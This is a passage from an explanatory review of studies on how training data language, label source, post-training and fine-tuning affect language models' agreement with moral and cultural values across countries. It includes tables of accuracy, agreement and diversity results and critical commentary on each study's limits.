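| | Training examples in Japanese | Training examples in English |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from Japan | 77% | 71% |
| Labels from the United States, Canada and Britain | 63% | 64% |

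Changing who made the judgments raised accuracy by about 11 points on average, while changing the language of the examples raised it by about 2. In all three models, Japanese judgments translated into English helped more than Western judgments translated into Japanese, though in one model the difference was under a point.

This suggests that text in a language helps mainly when it expresses the judgments of people who speak that language, which translated web pages may not do. But the two collections came from different crowdworking sites, and the test scenarios came from the same collection as the Japanese training examples. Some of the advantage could come from learning that collection's style rather than Japanese morality.

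In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a training set and a test of Sri Lankan values for Sinhala, a low-resource language. They surveyed 205 Sri Lankan volunteers and kept the 40 values that more than half of them endorsed, such as hospitality, modesty and non-violence. They used a language model to turn Sri Lankan news stories into 120,000 training examples, each explaining how a situation reflected one of these values. The test had 1,000 items, each requiring a model to choose which of two statements was justifiable.

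| | Accuracy in Sinhala before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 74% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 66% | 41% |

The Qwen models' large gains may have little to do with Sri Lankan values. The training also included 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala, and no model was trained on those alone. The smaller Qwen model gave invalid answers 18% of the time before training and less than 1% of the time afterwards. Learning to read Sinhala and follow the format could account for much of its improvement.

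Gemma 4 31B scored 96% in Sinhala without any of this training, so the test may mostly measure language skills and widely shared values. Telling models to judge by Sri Lankan values instead of universal ones also made little difference. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya did worse because the training recipe didn't suit it, and because learning to write explanations didn't prepare it to choose between statements.

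### Correct and corrupted labels in one language

In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether moral training in one language carries over to others. They translated moral questions based on ETHICS into Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and trained Llama 3 8B in one language at a time. They trained some versions on correct labels and others on deliberately corrupted ones.

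The table shows each version's average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the four languages it was not trained in. The averages are calculated from Zhou and colleagues' published accuracies.

| Training language | Correct labels, sentences | Correct labels, paragraphs | Corrupted labels, sentences | Corrupted labels, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +3.5 | +6.4 | −3.9 | −4.3 |
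| Chinese | +2.7 | +11.5 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
| Russian | +8.9 | +6.6 | −6.0 | −8.2 |
| Vietnamese | +6.3 | +12.3 | −2.0 | −7.4 |
| Indonesian | +6.8 | +14.9 | −3.5 | −7.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages (Vietnamese and Indonesian in their study) have the strongest influence on the others, both good and bad. Their paragraph results with correct labels support this, but their sentence results don't, because there training on Russian helped most and corrupted English labels did more harm than corrupted Vietnamese ones. The paragraph scores for English and Russian training are also almost identical in all five languages, which could be a copying error. Neither Vietnamese nor Indonesian is low-resource by Kazemi and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1% of websites.

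The clearest finding is that training a model in one language where it is weak can also improve its accuracy in another. Training on Indonesian sentences raised accuracy in Vietnamese by 16 points, while training on English sentences raised it by less than one point. The model started out weak in both Indonesian and Vietnamese, so it may have learned something general about handling moral questions outside English.

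All of these figures measure accuracy against labels that originally came from English speakers, so a gain in Vietnamese doesn't show closer agreement with people in Vietnam.

### Post-training as the rival cause

Training on moral labels and values, as in these experiments, is a form of post-training, so the results also support the rival explanation that agreement depends mainly on what developers do after pretraining. Studies by Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. had already shown that post-training can change a model's opinions within one language. Jinnai's second experiment suggests that post-training can also change them across languages, and without moral labels.

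Jinnai took real requests from English-speaking chatbot users, translated them into Japanese and had a Japanese model write two replies to each. A second model chose the better reply. About 80% of the second model's training messages were in English or Spanish, and 0.4% were in Japanese. After preference optimization on these choices, the Japanese model's accuracy on the Japanese moral scenarios rose from 56% to 72%. Training it directly on Japanese labels had raised accuracy to 78%.

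General training based mostly on non-Japanese preferences produced nearly three-quarters as much improvement as training on Japanese moral labels. The model started close to guessing, and its score on a general test of Japanese ability also rose, so much of the improvement may come from understanding the task better. Japan and the West also share some moral judgments, which the model could learn from any sensible feedback.

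In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They found that safety training often stops models from expressing cultural values they have learned, but doesn't erase those values. If so, low agreement with a survey doesn't always mean that the pretraining corpus lacked the relevant text.

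Pretraining data still matters. Waight and colleagues gave all their copies of Llama 2 identical post-training, but the copies answered differently. But that post-training was brief and left out the preference optimization that commercial assistants usually get, which might have reduced the differences.

### One group's gain can be another's loss

Fine-tuning a model to agree with one group can make it agree less with others. Czolgowski and Iyasele showed this with Bielik, a Polish model, and Qwen3-4B, a Chinese one. The five types of person whose answers each model matched worst were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen.

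They then trained each model on those groups' most common answers to WVS questions unrelated to religion, and tested it on a question about how important God is in a person's life, rated from 1 to 10. The table shows how the average distance from human answers changed.

| | Bielik, trained on Americans' answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups used in training | 17% closer | 14% further |
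| Other American groups | 6% further | 14% closer |
| Other Chinese groups | 50% further | 28% further |
| Slovak groups | 10% closer | 2% further |

Bielik appears to have learned to give higher answers for every group. Americans average 6.7 on this question and Slovaks 6.4, so higher answers better matched both the targeted Americans and most Slovak groups. Chinese respondents average only 2.8, and the five groups that Bielik matched worst after training were all older Chinese people. Checking only the five targeted groups would have made the training look successful.

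Qwen's answers became less like those of the people it was trained to resemble, although this change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small, or that its earlier post-training favored religious answers. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only one question in three countries.

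### Closer on average, but less varied

Training on many countries at once can create another problem. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. They prompted the models in English to answer as particular people, described by details such as country, age and education.

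They scored agreement with the same kind of partial credit that AlKhamissi and colleagues used for Egyptians and Americans. They also measured *diversity*, or how much a model's answers differ between people from different countries:

diversity = average of (1 − similarity of the answers given for two people from different countries)

Both scores run from 0 to 100. Agreement rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. The table also shows how often the models chose the most common human answer.

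| | Diversity before | Diversity after | Most common answer before | Most common answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 41% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40% | 55% |
| People | 37.9 | | 50% | |

The models' answers moved closer to people's answers on average, but the models became worse at telling countries apart. Agreement also fell for some groups. For one Nigerian profile, it fell in all the model families, including from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen models.

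The scoring partly explains how this can happen. On one question, 54% of people said they trust people of another nationality somewhat, 27% not very much and 15% not at all, which leaves about 4% who trust them completely. Nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Suppose a model can't tell which people hold which view. With partial credit, its expected scores would be:

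| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Always "trust somewhat" | 79 |
| Always "do not trust very much" | 74 |
| Answers drawn at random in the same proportions as people's | 73 |

A model that gives everyone the same minority answer therefore scores slightly higher than one that reproduces people's range of answers exactly. Training that rewards closeness to each person's answer can also push a model toward giving everyone the same answer, because a middle answer is rarely far from what any one person said.

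Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, so they don't know whether preference optimization would have the same effect. A model that learned from more Swahili text during pretraining might not lose variety this way, because people who argue in print rarely all give the middle answer.
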